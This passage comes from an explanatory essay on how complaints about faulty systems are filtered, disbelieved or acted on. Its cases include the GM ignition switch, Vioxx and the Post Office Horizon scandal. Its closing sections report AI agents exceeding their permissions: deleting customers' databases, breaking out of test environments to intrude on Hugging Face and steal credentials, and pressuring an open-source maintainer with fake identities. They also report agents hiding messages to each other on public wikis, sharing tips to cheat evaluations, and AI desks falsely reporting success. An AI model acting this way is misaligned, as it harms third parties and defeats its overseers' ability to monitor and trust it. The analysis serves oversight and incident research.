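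Customers also complained to General Motors. At the House Oversight and Investigations subcommittee's hearing *GM Ignition Switch Recall*, the chairman said that complaints about another model, the Chevrolet Cobalt, began as soon as it went on sale in 2004. In June 2005, a Cobalt owner wrote to the company and sent the regulator a copy. The owner identified the switch as the cause and wrote, "This is a safety/recall issue if there ever was one."

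General Motors knew about the stalling but classed it as a nuisance. Anton Valukas, who investigated for the company, found that engineers reasoned a driver could still wrestle a stalled car to the side of the road, CBS News reports. General Motors rejected a change to the key that would have cost less than a dollar a car, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Attorney of the Southern District of New York Announces Criminal Charges*.

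Nobody had linked the reports of engines stalling to the reports of airbags failing to open in crashes until February 2007, when a Wisconsin state trooper did so while investigating a fatal accident. The trooper searched the regulator's website and found five complaints about Cobalt ignitions switching off, three of which mentioned a knee or leg touching the key or key chain. Two of the regulator's staff reviewed the trooper's report that year but missed the link. In November 2007 the regulator considered investigating the airbags and decided against it. The employee who was supposed to monitor the issue left in 2008, and nobody took over.

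By the time of the recall in February 2014, the regulator had received 9,266 complaints about the affected models, though many were probably about other faults. That year, one employee did the initial screening of complaints for all makes of car, about 330 a day. The employee spent seconds on each, set about 90% aside, and estimated that at least half of all complaints named the wrong part.

A program that grouped complaints by meaning might have shortened some of this delay by connecting "knee" and "key" years before the trooper did. It could not have shortened the last part. The U.S. Department of Justice says General Motors knew by spring 2012 that the switch could disable airbags but told the regulator about 20 months later, although the law allowed five days. By June 2015, the company's compensation fund had approved 114 death claims.

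### A painkiller that caused heart attacks

With the painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, the delay came at a much earlier stage. Doctors and patients could have reported heart attacks and strokes among users from the drug's launch in 1999, but very few did. The manufacturer withdrew it in September 2004, after a trial showed that it raised the risk of both.

Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018), in *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, reviewed the World Health Organization's collection of voluntary reports. The first report naming rofecoxib as the suspected cause of a heart attack arrived in the last quarter of 2003. The reports first crossed the usual threshold for a warning a year later, just after the drug was withdrawn. Of the 2,422 heart attacks eventually reported, 93% had happened before the withdrawal but were reported only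 after it.

The patients knew they had had heart attacks, but heart attacks are common among older people, so they and their doctors had no reason to suspect the drug. News of the withdrawal gave them a reason to suspect it, and possibly a reason to sue.

Medical records don't depend on anyone suspecting the drug. When Patadia and colleagues compared rofecoxib prescriptions with heart attacks in European databases covering 30 million people, a strong signal appeared in the third quarter of 2000. They note that the method does not correct for other differences between patients, and that getting access to the data can take six months to a year. In *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real-World Data*, Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026) used records from British family doctors to compare patients' use of rofecoxib just before a heart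 attack, a stroke or heart failure with the same patients' use in earlier months. The signal appeared two years after launch, compared with three years for a more standard method that compared these patients with similar ones.

Both teams already knew which drug and which harm to look for. A regulator in 2001 would have had to test thousands of drug-harm combinations and investigate the false alarms. Someone would also have had to believe the result. A trial in 2000 had already found heart attacks in 0.5% of patients on rofecoxib and 0.1% of those on an older painkiller, but the accepted explanation was that the older drug protected the heart.

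Earlier reports don't necessarily lead to faster action. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* found a median of six years between the first reported reaction and the first withdrawal, and three years for drugs launched after 1960. The interval was no shorter when the first report came sooner after launch.

### Delays compared

The clocks in this table start and stop at different points, so it shows the scale of each delay and not an exact ranking.

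| Case | Measured from and to | Delay | Where the time went |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIVER at WeChat | Arrival of messages to alert | Seconds | Computing |
| Customer-reported incidents at Microsoft, 2022 | Start of incident to detection | About 10.7 times as long as with monitors | Harm to report |
| GPT-4o's flattery, 2025 | Start of release to recognition | 3 days | Watching early use |
| Claude Code's deletion bug, 2026 | Release to repair | 15 days | Over a week to find and confirm the cause |
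| Anthropic's misrouted requests, 2025 | First effect to start of investigation | About 3 weeks | Telling reports from normal variation |
| Drugs launched after 1960 and later withdrawn | First reported reaction to withdrawal | 3 years (median) | After the first report |
| Rofecoxib | Launch to warning from voluntary reports | Over 5 years | Suspecting the drug |
| General Motors' switch | First complaint to the regulator to recall | Over 10 years | Linking stalls to airbags, then disclosure |

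The AI faults came to light much faster than the faults in the drug and the car. Millions of people use these models every day and could see for themselves that the replies were odd. The table also includes only faults that somebody eventually found, so it may be missing slower cases, such as an agent that has been discarding scanned CVs for years without anyone noticing.

### The cost of waiting

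If a fault does a steady amount of harm, the damage before anyone recognises it is

harm before detection = harm per day × delay

Suppose the shop's agent falsely promises a £40 refund 200 times a day. Those promises total £8,000 a day, or £144,000 over the 18 days. Automating triage and halving the engineer's search would save two days, or £16,000.

The shop can still pay the refunds, so its lasting loss is smaller. If each late refund costs £5 to sort out, the 3,600 cases cost £18,000, plus any lost goodwill. If one failure in a hundred leads to a complaint, about 3,560 of the 3,600 customers owed refunds will never write in, so the shop must find them in its payment records.

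The harm per day often changes over time. If the number of false promises doubles every week, starting from 200 a day, the agent makes 1,400 in the first week, 2,800 in the second and 5,600 in the third. Recognising the fault after two weeks instead of three would prevent 57% of the harm. Anthropic's misrouting bug also spread to far more requests before the company fixed it.

The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of the harm caused by the delay with rofecoxib. Moslemzadeh and colleagues take one trial's finding of 16 extra heart attacks or strokes per 1,000 patients and multiply it by more than 80 million users, which gives 1.3 million. That is probably too high, because their own data clearly showed a raised risk only after three months of continuous use, and many people take painkillers for less time than that. But even a tenth of that total would be about 2,000 cases for each month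 the drug was on the market.

### Harm that nobody can undo

The formula treats harm as something that builds up from zero. When an agent deletes a customer's only copy of a database, the full loss occurs at once. A better formula for irreversible harm is

harm before detection = first loss + further harm per day × delay

Suppose an agent handles 100,000 tasks a day, deletes a database once in every 100,000 tasks on average, and does £200,000 of damage each time. If the operator recognises the fault three days after the first deletion, it can expect to lose four databases, or £800,000. If the first customer reports the loss immediately and the operator stops the agent at once, the first database is still lost, but the expected damage falls by £600,000 to £200,000.

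How much a fast report helps after a leak depends on what the agent leaked. If it published a password, the operator can change it, and an earlier report gives an attacker less time to use it. If it published a list of patients' diagnoses, the operator can take the page down but can't recover copies that people have already made. Poor answers are usually easier to correct, unless somebody has already acted on one.

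Some harm can be undone only for a limited time. If the operator keeps backups for 30 days, it can restore a database when the complaint arrives on day 18 but not when it arrives on day 40. Evidence expires too. If the operator keeps logs for only 20 days, a complaint in the fourth week arrives after the records that would explain it are deleted.

An operator can therefore make slow complaints more useful by delaying permanent harm. When the agent deletes files, for example, the system can hide them and erase them 30 days later. If complaints take 18 days to arrive, as at the shop, that leaves time to recover the files, but a seven-day hold wouldn't. For actions that can't be held back, such as sending a confidential file to a stranger, the operator must add a safeguard beforehand, for example a person's approval.

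### Staged release

In a staged release, a company gives a new version to a small share of its users and widens the release if nothing goes wrong. This reduces the number of people who encounter a fault, which also means fewer people can report it.

Suppose the shop gives a faulty version to 1% of its customers. The agent makes two false promises a day instead of 200, and the extra complaints fall from two a day to one every 50 days. If the shop counts this group's complaints separately, the ordinary refund complaints in that count also fall to 1% of their previous number. Complaints of both kinds take a hundred times as long to build up, so the shop needs 400 days to recognise a pattern instead of four. The agent still makes 800 false promises during that stage.

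The benefit comes from the other stages. Customers wait ten days and engineers need two, however many users have the new version, and during that time a small release does less harm. With 14 days for these fixed stages, releasing to a share s of customers gives

days until recognition = 14 + 4/s

false promises by then = 200s × (14 + 4/s) = 2,800s + 800

| Share of customers | Days until recognition | False promises by then |
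|---|---|---|
| 100% | 18 | 3,600 |
| 10% | 54 | 1,080 |
| 1% | 414 | 828 |

Starting with 10% of customers prevents 2,520 false promises and takes 36 days longer than a full release. Starting with 1% prevents only 252 more and takes almost another year. The shop also has to know which customers have the new version, because if it pooled everyone's refund complaints, the wait under the earlier formula would be 9 × 1 ÷ 0.02², or 22,500 days (about 62 years).

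No company would wait 414 days. If the shop widens the release after two weeks, only customers from the first three days will have had time to notice the missing money and write, and the chance that the fault has caused even one complaint is about 6%. The absence of complaints would then be almost no evidence that the fault is absent. Anthropic's misrouting bug was in effect an unplanned staged release, and nobody investigated it for weeks while it affected 0.8% of requests.

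Staged release works much better against common faults. If the new version fails a tenth of its tasks, the 1% of customers who receive it will encounter 100 failures and send about one complaint a day. Even with the ten-day wait, about three complaints would arrive within two weeks, whereas the shop would normally expect 0.14 complaints about refunds from so small a group in that time. The agent would have failed 1,400 tasks by then, compared with 140,000 in a full release.

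Starting with a small release works worst against rare faults. An agent that deletes a database once in 100,000 tasks would have an 87% chance of deleting none in two weeks at 1%. By the 3/n rule, a 95% chance of seeing the fault would take 300 days at 1%, compared with three days in a full release. Starting small still limits the losses after the first deletion. If the operator takes three days to respond, it can expect to lose another three databases in a full release, but only 0.03 at 1%.

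The shop could get reports sooner by inviting volunteers who report problems readily. If they reported every kind of fault three times as often, the 400 days would fall to about 133. But volunteers may use the agent differently from other customers. If they never ask for a refund split between a card and a voucher, they won't encounter the fault in those refunds.

A random audit makes better use of a small release. At 1%, the agent handles 1,000 tasks a day, few enough to compare every promised refund with the bank's records. If 0.2% of tasks fail in this way, the shop needs to check about 1,500 tasks, or a day and a half's worth, for a 95% chance of including at least one failure. Even after waiting three more days for payments to reach the bank, the shop would probably find the fault before the first customer complained.

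## Reports that are filtered out or disbelieved

A report that arrives in time helps only if somebody with power over the agent believes it and traces the harm to the agent. The best-documented failure of this sixth premise involved accounting software, not AI. For nearly twenty years, people who ran British post office branches reported that the software was showing losses that had never happened, and the Post Office trusted the software's figures over their reports.

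### The Horizon system

The Post Office began installing Horizon, a till and accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in September 1999. Postmasters ran local branches under contract. In *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"*, the High Court judge Fraser (2019) describes how the system worked. Every four or five weeks, postmasters counted their cash and stock, and Horizon compared the count with its own records. They had to pay any shortfall under £150 at once, but could ask for time to pay a larger one. The branch could not trade in the next period until the postmaster had either paid or asked for time.

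Horizon had no button for disputing a figure, and its chief architect told the court that this was deliberate. A postmaster who disagreed with a figure had to ring a helpline, and the accounts contained no record of the dispute.

The first volume of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's findings (2025) says that some Fujitsu employees knew before the launch that Horizon could show false losses. Postmasters began to complain about the system almost as soon as they got it. The inquiry found that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the first version could make such errors, yet the organisation "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate".

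Between 2000 and 2013 the Post Office used Horizon's figures to prosecute postmasters in England and Wales for theft, fraud and false accounting. Courts wrongly convicted many hundreds of people, and the Post Office wrongly held many thousands liable for losses. About 10,000 people were eligible for compensation by mid-2025. At least 59 people had contemplated suicide, and the inquiry saw a "real possibility" that 13 had killed themselves because of what happened, according to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*.

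About 555 postmasters eventually sued. In December 2019 Fraser found that the first version of Horizon was "not remotely robust" and that bugs had caused false shortfalls many times. The Post Office's own expert accepted that there was strong evidence of at least 12 bugs with a lasting effect on branch accounts.

### What happened to the postmasters' reports

A postmaster could report little besides the missing sum. Branches could see their transaction logs for only 42 days, later 60. Keystroke records were in audit data that the Post Office had to request from Fujitsu, which charged for requests. Fujitsu's staff could also insert transactions that looked like the postmaster's own into a branch's accounts. Fujitsu kept no logs of its most powerful users before 2009, and until July 2015 it recorded only when they logged on and off.

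The Post Office relied on Fujitsu to diagnose faults, so the company that ran the system also judged the complaints about it. Fraser found that Fujitsu regularly used "user error" as a catch-all explanation, which then had to be ruled out to Fujitsu's satisfaction. Too often, Fujitsu closed an incident with a misleading code even though the incident record concluded that the user could not be to blame. Fujitsu sometimes blamed the user even when engineers or the Post Office's own auditors had seen the fault happen. In February 2006 a Fujitsu employee wrote that one problem "has been around for years and affects a number of sites most weeks". Other employees debated in the records whether to tell the Post Office or the postmasters about bugs.

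One report reached the chief executive, Paula Vennells, who on 1 July 2016 asked for a point-by-point answer to a campaigner's article about Horizon. A colleague ordered an urgent review, then told the reviewers to "stand down" later the same day. The Post Office blacked out the reasons for stopping the review in the emails it gave the court, and Fraser could think of no good reason. That month the board heard that the organisation's IT was not fit for purpose, while the Post Office's solicitors wrote to the postmasters that investigations had consistently pointed to human error or dishonesty.

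It is still unclear how much of this was disbelief and how much was concealment. The inquiry's five remaining volumes should help, but its chair said in July 2026 that they were still some months away (Williams, 2026, *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*). Better reasoning about complaints would help people who sincerely trusted Horizon, but it would not stop people who already knew about its faults from concealing them.

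### How many complaints should change a confident mind

Suppose the staff sincerely believe, with 99% confidence, that the system is sound. Bayes' rule says how far each new piece of evidence should move them. In its odds form it is a single multiplication:

odds of a fault after the report = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio of a report is the probability of getting it if there is a fault, divided by the probability of getting it if there isn't. If we start out 99% confident that the system has no fault, the odds of a fault are 1 to 99. Suppose a report from someone who has carefully recounted the till is three times as likely if the system is faulty as if it isn't. If the reports are independent, each one triples the odds of a fault.

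| Independent reports | Odds of a fault | Probability of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| 1 | 3 to 99 | 3% |
| 3 | 27 to 99 | 21% |
| 4 | 81 to 99 | 45% |
| 5 | 243 to 99 | 71% |
| 8 | 6,561 to 99 | 98.5% |

Five reports are enough to make a fault more likely than not, or nine if the staff start out 99.99% confident that there is no fault. If each report is only 1.2 times as likely under a fault, the staff need 26 at the original starting confidence. Only people who start at exactly 100% can never change their minds, because their odds of a fault are zero and remain zero when multiplied.

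The table leaves out the time that passes without complaints, which a company should also count. The refund shop, for example, expects one complaint a day about missing refunds if its agent works and three a day if it has the timeout fault. If complaints follow a Poisson distribution, each complaint multiplies the odds of the fault by 3, and each day that passes divides them by e², or about 7.4, because a faulty agent should have produced more complaints by then. Twelve complaints in four days would raise the staff's estimate of the probability of the fault from 1% to 64%. Four complaints in four days would lower it from 1% to about 0.03%.

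### How the evidence stops adding up

An organisation can block this calculation without anyone deciding to ignore complaints, most simply by judging each one separately. An investigator who starts out 99% confident in the system should still be 97% confident after reading one report, so closing the case looks reasonable. If each new investigator starts again at 99%, the organisation can close 500 cases this way without anyone's confidence falling below 97%. Fujitsu had no central count of the bugs it had found through postmasters' reports, so nobody could easily have combined the evidence.

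Staff may also treat later complaints as copies of the first. The first then triples the odds of a fault, the rest leave them unchanged, and the probability stays at 3% however many arrive. Sometimes this is right, for example when people complain after reading the same article or one program writes fifty reports, but staff can check. Complaints that came in before the publicity can't have been prompted by it, and shortfalls at separate branches in different months are separate events even if the postmasters later join the same campaign. If each later complaint multiplies the odds by even 1.2, twenty of them after the first make a fault more likely than not.

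Treating people who complain as suspects does more damage. The Post Office attributed the claimants' shortfalls to carelessness, fault or crime. By this reasoning, a thief would blame the computer too, so a complaint is equally likely whether or not the system works. The likelihood ratio is then one, and even a thousand complaints provide no evidence of a fault.

Suspicion also produces figures that seem to confirm it. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), courts convicted more than 900 postmasters between 1999 and 2015, or more than fifty a year, compared with 90 in the previous 11 years, or about eight a year. Most of those 90 convictions came after a pilot of Horizon began in 1996. The new software may have exposed some real thefts that paper accounts had hidden, but a sudden rise in convictions just as postmasters' accounts moved to a new computer system is also evidence against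 the system. Anyone who counted each conviction as proof that postmasters steal would have found the next postmaster even less believable. Closure codes can have the same effect, because every case that Fujitsu closed as user error made Horizon's record look better. The court heard a tally of these codes, which Fraser rejected as wholly unreliable.

Suspicion is sometimes justified, so the solution is to look for evidence that a careless or dishonest person would be unlikely to produce. One witness, Mr Latif, was a postmaster whom the Post Office had trusted to train others. He moved £2,000 between two terminals by the usual steps, and the money vanished from Horizon. If a report like his, or a report of a failure that an engineer witnessed, is 50 times as likely when there is a fault as when there isn't, one such report raises the staff's estimate of the probability of a fault from 1% to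 34%, and a second independent one raises it to 96%.

### Two chances in a million

The Post Office's expert, Robert Worden, gave the court a statistical argument for disbelieving the postmasters. He calculated that a typical bug had about two chances in a million of affecting a given claimant's branch in a given month, and concluded that Horizon would have needed some 50,000 serious bugs for the postmasters to be right. The Post Office's barrister suggested that a postmaster was more likely to be hit by lightning than to lose money to a bug.

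Fraser rejected the calculation because it assumed that bugs affected branches at random and that the claimants were a random sample of postmasters. One bug seems to have affected only outreach branches, a small minority, and another only branches that exchanged foreign currency. The claimants were in the case because they believed bugs had affected them.

The calculation also estimated the chance that any given set of accounts was wrong, when the relevant figure was the chance that a disputed set was wrong. Horizon produced about 3 million sets of branch accounts. Suppose that bugs put a false shortfall into 1,000 of them and that every affected postmaster objected, while another 1,000 postmasters objected to shortfalls that were real. A random set of accounts would have a 1 in 3,000 chance of containing a false shortfall, but a disputed shortfall would have a 1 in 2 chance of being false.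 Similarly, an agent's 99.9% success rate is little help in judging whether a particular complaint is right, because the complaint is itself a reason to think that the task may be among the failures.

Fraser preferred to examine each branch's accounts for the period in question rather than use statistics. Bayes' rule can show that a system probably has a fault, but somebody still has to examine the accounts to find out whether the fault caused a particular loss.

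### The presumption that computers work

English criminal law also favoured Horizon. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that courts presume a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. The accused can rebut the presumption, but Mayer Brown points out that this puts the burden on the party that knows the technology least. A postmaster would have needed to know that Fujitsu's incident records existed, and then to obtain them.

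The rule was the opposite until 1999, when Parliament repealed section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, which had required anyone who relied on a computer record to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament acted on the advice of the Law Commission, which reviews the law. According to Mason (2025), in *The use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, the Commission based its reasoning on breath-testing devices, which are far simpler than an accounting network. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* reports the barrister Paul Marshall's criticism that the Commission wrongly thought most computer errors were either obvious or the operator's fault. One of Horizon's bugs was neither, and it probably went undiscovered from 2010 until 2015.

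Reform has been slow. In May 2022 a minister said the government had no plans to review the presumption, since it was rebuttable (Parallel Parliament's *Admissibility of Evidence* (2022)). In January 2025 the government asked for evidence on changing it. In a press release from the Ministry of Justice (2025), the justice minister Sarah Sackman criticised "no questions asked" acceptance of digital evidence, though the government also worried about delaying prosecutions. Computer Weekly reports that BCS, the professional body for computing, called the presumption "increasingly unfit". One peer thought the request for evidence was only "half a consultation" (Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]*). The presumption was still in force on 10 March 2026, when the House of Lords discussed changing practice through the rules of criminal procedure and a peer asked the government to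 deal with civil cases too (Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026)).

The proposed reform would cover evidence generated by software, including AI, but not evidence that a device merely records, according to EWI's *Call for evidence Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). This distinction could be hard to apply to an agent. The arrival time of a customer's message and the shop agent's entry "refunded" both look like recordings, but the agent generated the entry after misreading a timeout.

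### AI agents on the support desk

Many companies now put an AI agent between customers and staff. The agent may answer a complaint, close it or summarise it for a person, and it can lose a report at any of these points.

In April 2025, users of the programming tool Cursor found that switching computers logged them out. When one of them asked support, an AI agent that signed its emails "Sam" replied that a new policy allowed only one device per subscription. Cursor had no such policy. The reply spread on Reddit and Hacker News, and some users cancelled before Michael Truell, a co-founder, wrote that an AI support bot had got it wrong. He added that the company was checking whether a change to its login security had caused the logouts. The bot had treated a report of a possible fault as a question about the rules. Users' anger at the invented rule exposed the mistake. If the bot had told them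 to clear their cookies instead, they might have put up with the logouts.

Estimates of how often AI desks wrongly close tickets vary widely. The company on Intercom's forum that audited its AI desk found only a handful of false resolutions, while agents in simulated airline and retail conversations falsely reported success about one time in ten. Neither figure is a good guide to support desks in general, and even an accurate average could hide errors concentrated in complaints about a single fault. Suppose the shop gets 1,260 complaints in a month, 60 of them from the refund fault. An AI desk that wrongly closes all 60 but handles the other 1,200 perfectly is still right about 95% of the time. These errors occur together because all 60 tickets lead the desk to the same false entry.

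An accurate summary can still do harm by omitting important facts. Suppose a customer writes that the agent confirmed a £40 refund on 3 February and that the bank has no record of any payment. "Customer asks about the status of a refund" is a fair summary, but it leaves out both facts that distinguish this complaint from one about a slow bank.

An agent and its support desk risk a common-cause failure when they run on the same model, read the same records or aim at the same target. Two copies of one model may misread an ambiguous refund rule in the same way. A desk that the company rewards for resolving tickets has a reason to accept the agent's report that a refund went through. Running the desk on a different model would help with the ambiguous rule, but not with a false record. Hiring people would not be enough either, since complaints about Horizon went to human staff, who trusted the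 computer. Whether the desk is run by people or a model, it needs to see the bank's own records to check that a refund was paid.

AI could also fix one of Horizon's failings. Software that groups similar complaints, as ByteDance's SkyNet does, could update the odds of a system fault with each new complaint, unless it is set to close each ticket separately.

### AI agents as first responders

When a monitor or a customer reports that a service has broken, an on-call engineer usually has to respond, sometimes in the middle of the night. Boris Tane, who has started a company to change this, argues that AI agents can now do most of this work. They would investigate, repair what they could and wake a human only for a new kind of problem, with the evidence already gathered. This would spare engineers many false alarms and probably get simple faults fixed sooner.

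Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, expects some teams to try Tane's plan and the agents to deal successfully with many incidents. But the plan relies on an agent recognising when a problem is beyond it. Hochstein fears a complex incident in which the agent tries a repair, makes things worse and keeps trying. Engineers who arrive late would then have to understand both the original fault and everything the agent has done since, perhaps while it is still working against them. Hochstein also expects more capable models to be harder to predict. He points to a security incident in which OpenAI's agents used previously unknown flaws to break through internal protections so they could get their work done.

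An AI first responder can wrongly decide that nothing is wrong, which is harder for people to notice than a wrong repair. If a shop's AI responder investigates a missing refund, finds "refunded" in the log and closes the alert, no engineer is told. The company would do better to let the agent start work at once but send a person every customer report that contradicts the agent's own log, even if the agent has marked the matter solved. There may be many such reports, so the person could read them in the morning unless the harm is severe or permanent.

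### Filtering fairly

Companies have to filter complaints because many are mistaken. The Post Office issued over 100,000 corrections to branch accounts every year from 2006, and postmasters disputed some of them. The Post Office said that 77% of the disputed corrections involving the bank Santander had been right, but it had no comprehensive records for the other disputes. By its own figure, a clerk who rejected every Santander dispute without reading it would have been right 77% of the time, but would also have rejected the 23% that were justified. A filter, whether a person or an AI model, is therefore better judged by the share of justified complaints it lets through than by its accuracy.

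A fair filter keeps the customer's original words and attachments and shows them to whoever reviews the case. Staff can then regroup old complaints when they learn what to look for, as the Wisconsin trooper did with the ignition switches. A fair filter also lets people record that they dispute a figure, which Horizon did not. It has a closing code for "cause unknown" so that unexplained cases aren't recorded as user error.

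Someone should also review closed complaints at random. If the AI desk wrongly closes 60 of the shop's 1,260 complaints, a person who checks about 60 a month has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. This takes ten hours at ten minutes each, and the reviewer also has to check with the bank. Random review is weakest for rare faults. If a fault caused only three complaints a month, the reviewer would have to check nearly two-thirds of all complaints to have the same chance of including one.

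Appeals can find some of those rare cases, because the person who suffered the error has a reason to persist. An appeal should go to a human who did not make the first decision and can look at evidence from outside the system. The company should count how many appeals succeed. If 23% do, the first decisions need attention, though a low figure may only mean that people have given up. The postmasters could ring the helpline, but they had to go to the High Court for a hearing that didn't depend on the Post Office's view of Horizon. The court ruled about twenty years after the first complaints.

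## Who noticed first in the agent incidents of 2025 and 2026

The postmasters noticed Horizon's errors early but could not get anyone with power over the system to acknowledge them. In the agent incidents of 2025 and 2026, some victims saw the damage at once and knew its cause. Others saw it but could not tell whose agent was responsible, and at least two noticed nothing until the agent's developer contacted them.

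Most of the agents in these incidents were being tested or trained by their developers, or in one case by a government institute, rather than working for customers. They reached computers and websites that belonged to third parties. Those third parties were therefore the people best placed to complain, but they had no reason to know that an AI company was involved.

### Deleted databases

In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's database. In April 2026, another coding agent deleted a database that a business relied on for its daily work. Both customers noticed at once. They could easily trace the deletions to the agents because they had set the agents to work themselves.

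The OECD incident monitor's entry *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) describes similar losses, in which OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol deleted users' files and entire databases without their consent. An AI system wrote the entry's explanation from a news article, so it is weak evidence for the details. According to the entry, OpenAI had already warned of such risks. If so, the users' losses confirmed a known danger.

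Because the loss is immediate, even a quick report mainly helps the customers who haven't lost anything yet.

### The intruder Hugging Face could not name

Hugging Face runs a platform where people share AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents broke into part of its production systems, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face detected the intrusion through its own monitoring, which uses a language model to separate real security signals from daily noise.

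Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the whole attack, but the company did not know which model powered the system. It had reported the intrusion to law enforcement agencies but could not name a suspect.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether the attacker had reached OpenAI's data. On 19 July, one of OpenAI's security tools flagged unusual activity in the company's own research systems. OpenAI writes in its technical report that nothing at the time connected this alert with Hugging Face.

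The two companies linked the attack to OpenAI on 20 July by comparing records. OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them in response to the attack, and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July, about ten days after the intrusion began.

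Hugging Face could limit the damage without knowing who the intruder was. *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, a Tom's Hardware article that relies on a Wall Street Journal report, says Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. But only OpenAI could stop the agents themselves, and they were still breaking into OpenAI's systems on 19 July.

OpenAI might have found out about the incident without Hugging Face's announcement, because its alert was internal and the stolen credentials pointed to the victim. It would still have needed Hugging Face's records to confirm what had happened. The announcement alone was not enough either, since OpenAI spent the first days thinking it might be a victim itself.

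### Warnings OpenAI already had

OpenAI's staff and monitoring tools had noticed parts of the problem three times before the alert of 19 July.

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents, and cases of forbidden internet access | The people who led the response in July did not know how significant this was |
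| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious activity on the research network | Responders traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation, and on-call staff advised that the evaluation need not stop |
| 5 July | Monitoring raised an alert after an internal service failed | Responders found that someone had gained administrator access, and took the service offline |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual use of internal accounts | OpenAI stopped the evaluations and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

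OpenAI's monitoring therefore did pick up some evidence, but different people held different pieces of it and nobody put them together. Similarly, nobody at Fujitsu kept a central count of the bugs behind postmasters' complaints. The June alert came two weeks before the intrusion. Stopping the evaluation then might have prevented the intrusion, although the agents had found ways out in other tests as well.

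Representative Casar's office, which has been pressing OpenAI for answers, objects in a letter that evaluations continued after both the June and July alerts. They resumed on 7 July after the second alert, once OpenAI had put some protections in place. OpenAI now accepts that some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that in September the company introduced a new process for reporting safety issues internally. That could help with observations like the one in late May, which reached somebody at the company but not the people who needed it.

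### The spam on DseWiki

DseWiki is a largely dormant German-language website about programming that anyone can edit. From mid-May 2026, OpenAI's agents used it to leave messages for each other, and made more than 15,000 edits. *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) describes their task as some kind of web-research benchmark. The harm was mostly clutter and lost time. According to Business Today (2026), a moderator first noticed the posts on 2 June and spent part of every evening for six weeks deleting pages, tens of hours in total.

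The moderator saw the problem within weeks but treated it as spam. About half of the accounts had names that suggested a connection with OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher", though anyone can register a name like that.

Outside researchers Sydney Von Arx, who heads the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd found the edits in late August. Unlike the moderator, they were searching for unauthorised activity by AI agents on the internet. They recognised the agents by their speed and by their interest in technical questions like those in AI companies' tests. Server logs also pointed to Microsoft computers of a kind that OpenAI sometimes uses, according to *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked German website, company reveals*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post.

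It is still unclear what OpenAI knew in June. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that the agents' activity stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI opened the site. The researchers concluded that employees had probably discovered the agents and shut them down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, argues that OpenAI knew before the Hugging Face intrusion. Reuters' sources said only that OpenAI officials had learned of the wiki activity "weeks ago", which on 4 September could mean June, July or August.

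The visits make it likely that somebody at OpenAI saw the wiki before the agents stopped. They don't show what that person understood, or whether any executive heard about it. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) sent OpenAI a letter on 9 September asking when it had found out.

OpenAI publicly acknowledged the incident on 5 September, the day after Reuters published the story. In a statement printed in full in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said it had considered the episode similar to misbehaviour it had already described in public. The statement does not give the date OpenAI discovered the episode. According to Casar's office, a footnote in an earlier OpenAI reply to Congress mentioned activities "in May and June 2026" without describing them. The footnote could refer to the wiki, the events inside OpenAI's own systems, or both. OpenAI also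 sent the European Commission a report on the wiki, but the Commission would not say when it received the report.

DseWiki gives the strongest evidence so far that outside signals can reveal that agents are gaming a metric. The agents' messages included tips for cheating on tasks OpenAI was using to assess them. The faults in Claude Code, by contrast, had escaped tests that nobody had tampered with. However, nobody outside OpenAI has shown how much the cheating raised the agents' scores, and OpenAI may have already known about it. The discovery also came from researchers who were looking for agents, not from the moderator who had to clean up after them.

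Other sites soon turned up. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* reports on ten of them, including a high-school teacher's chemistry site and the personal websites of Polish technology workers. Fortune (2026) reported that the list was still growing on 9 September. Helmut Leitner, who hosts six of the affected wikis, told Reuters that OpenAI had not contacted him.

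### A maintainer who said no

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was testing how well several models could solve a hacking challenge. It had deliberately given them internet access, and in 10 of 122 runs, agents took action against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

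The activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving one of its test systems, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that this was general network monitoring. AISI had nothing designed to watch the test itself as it ran.

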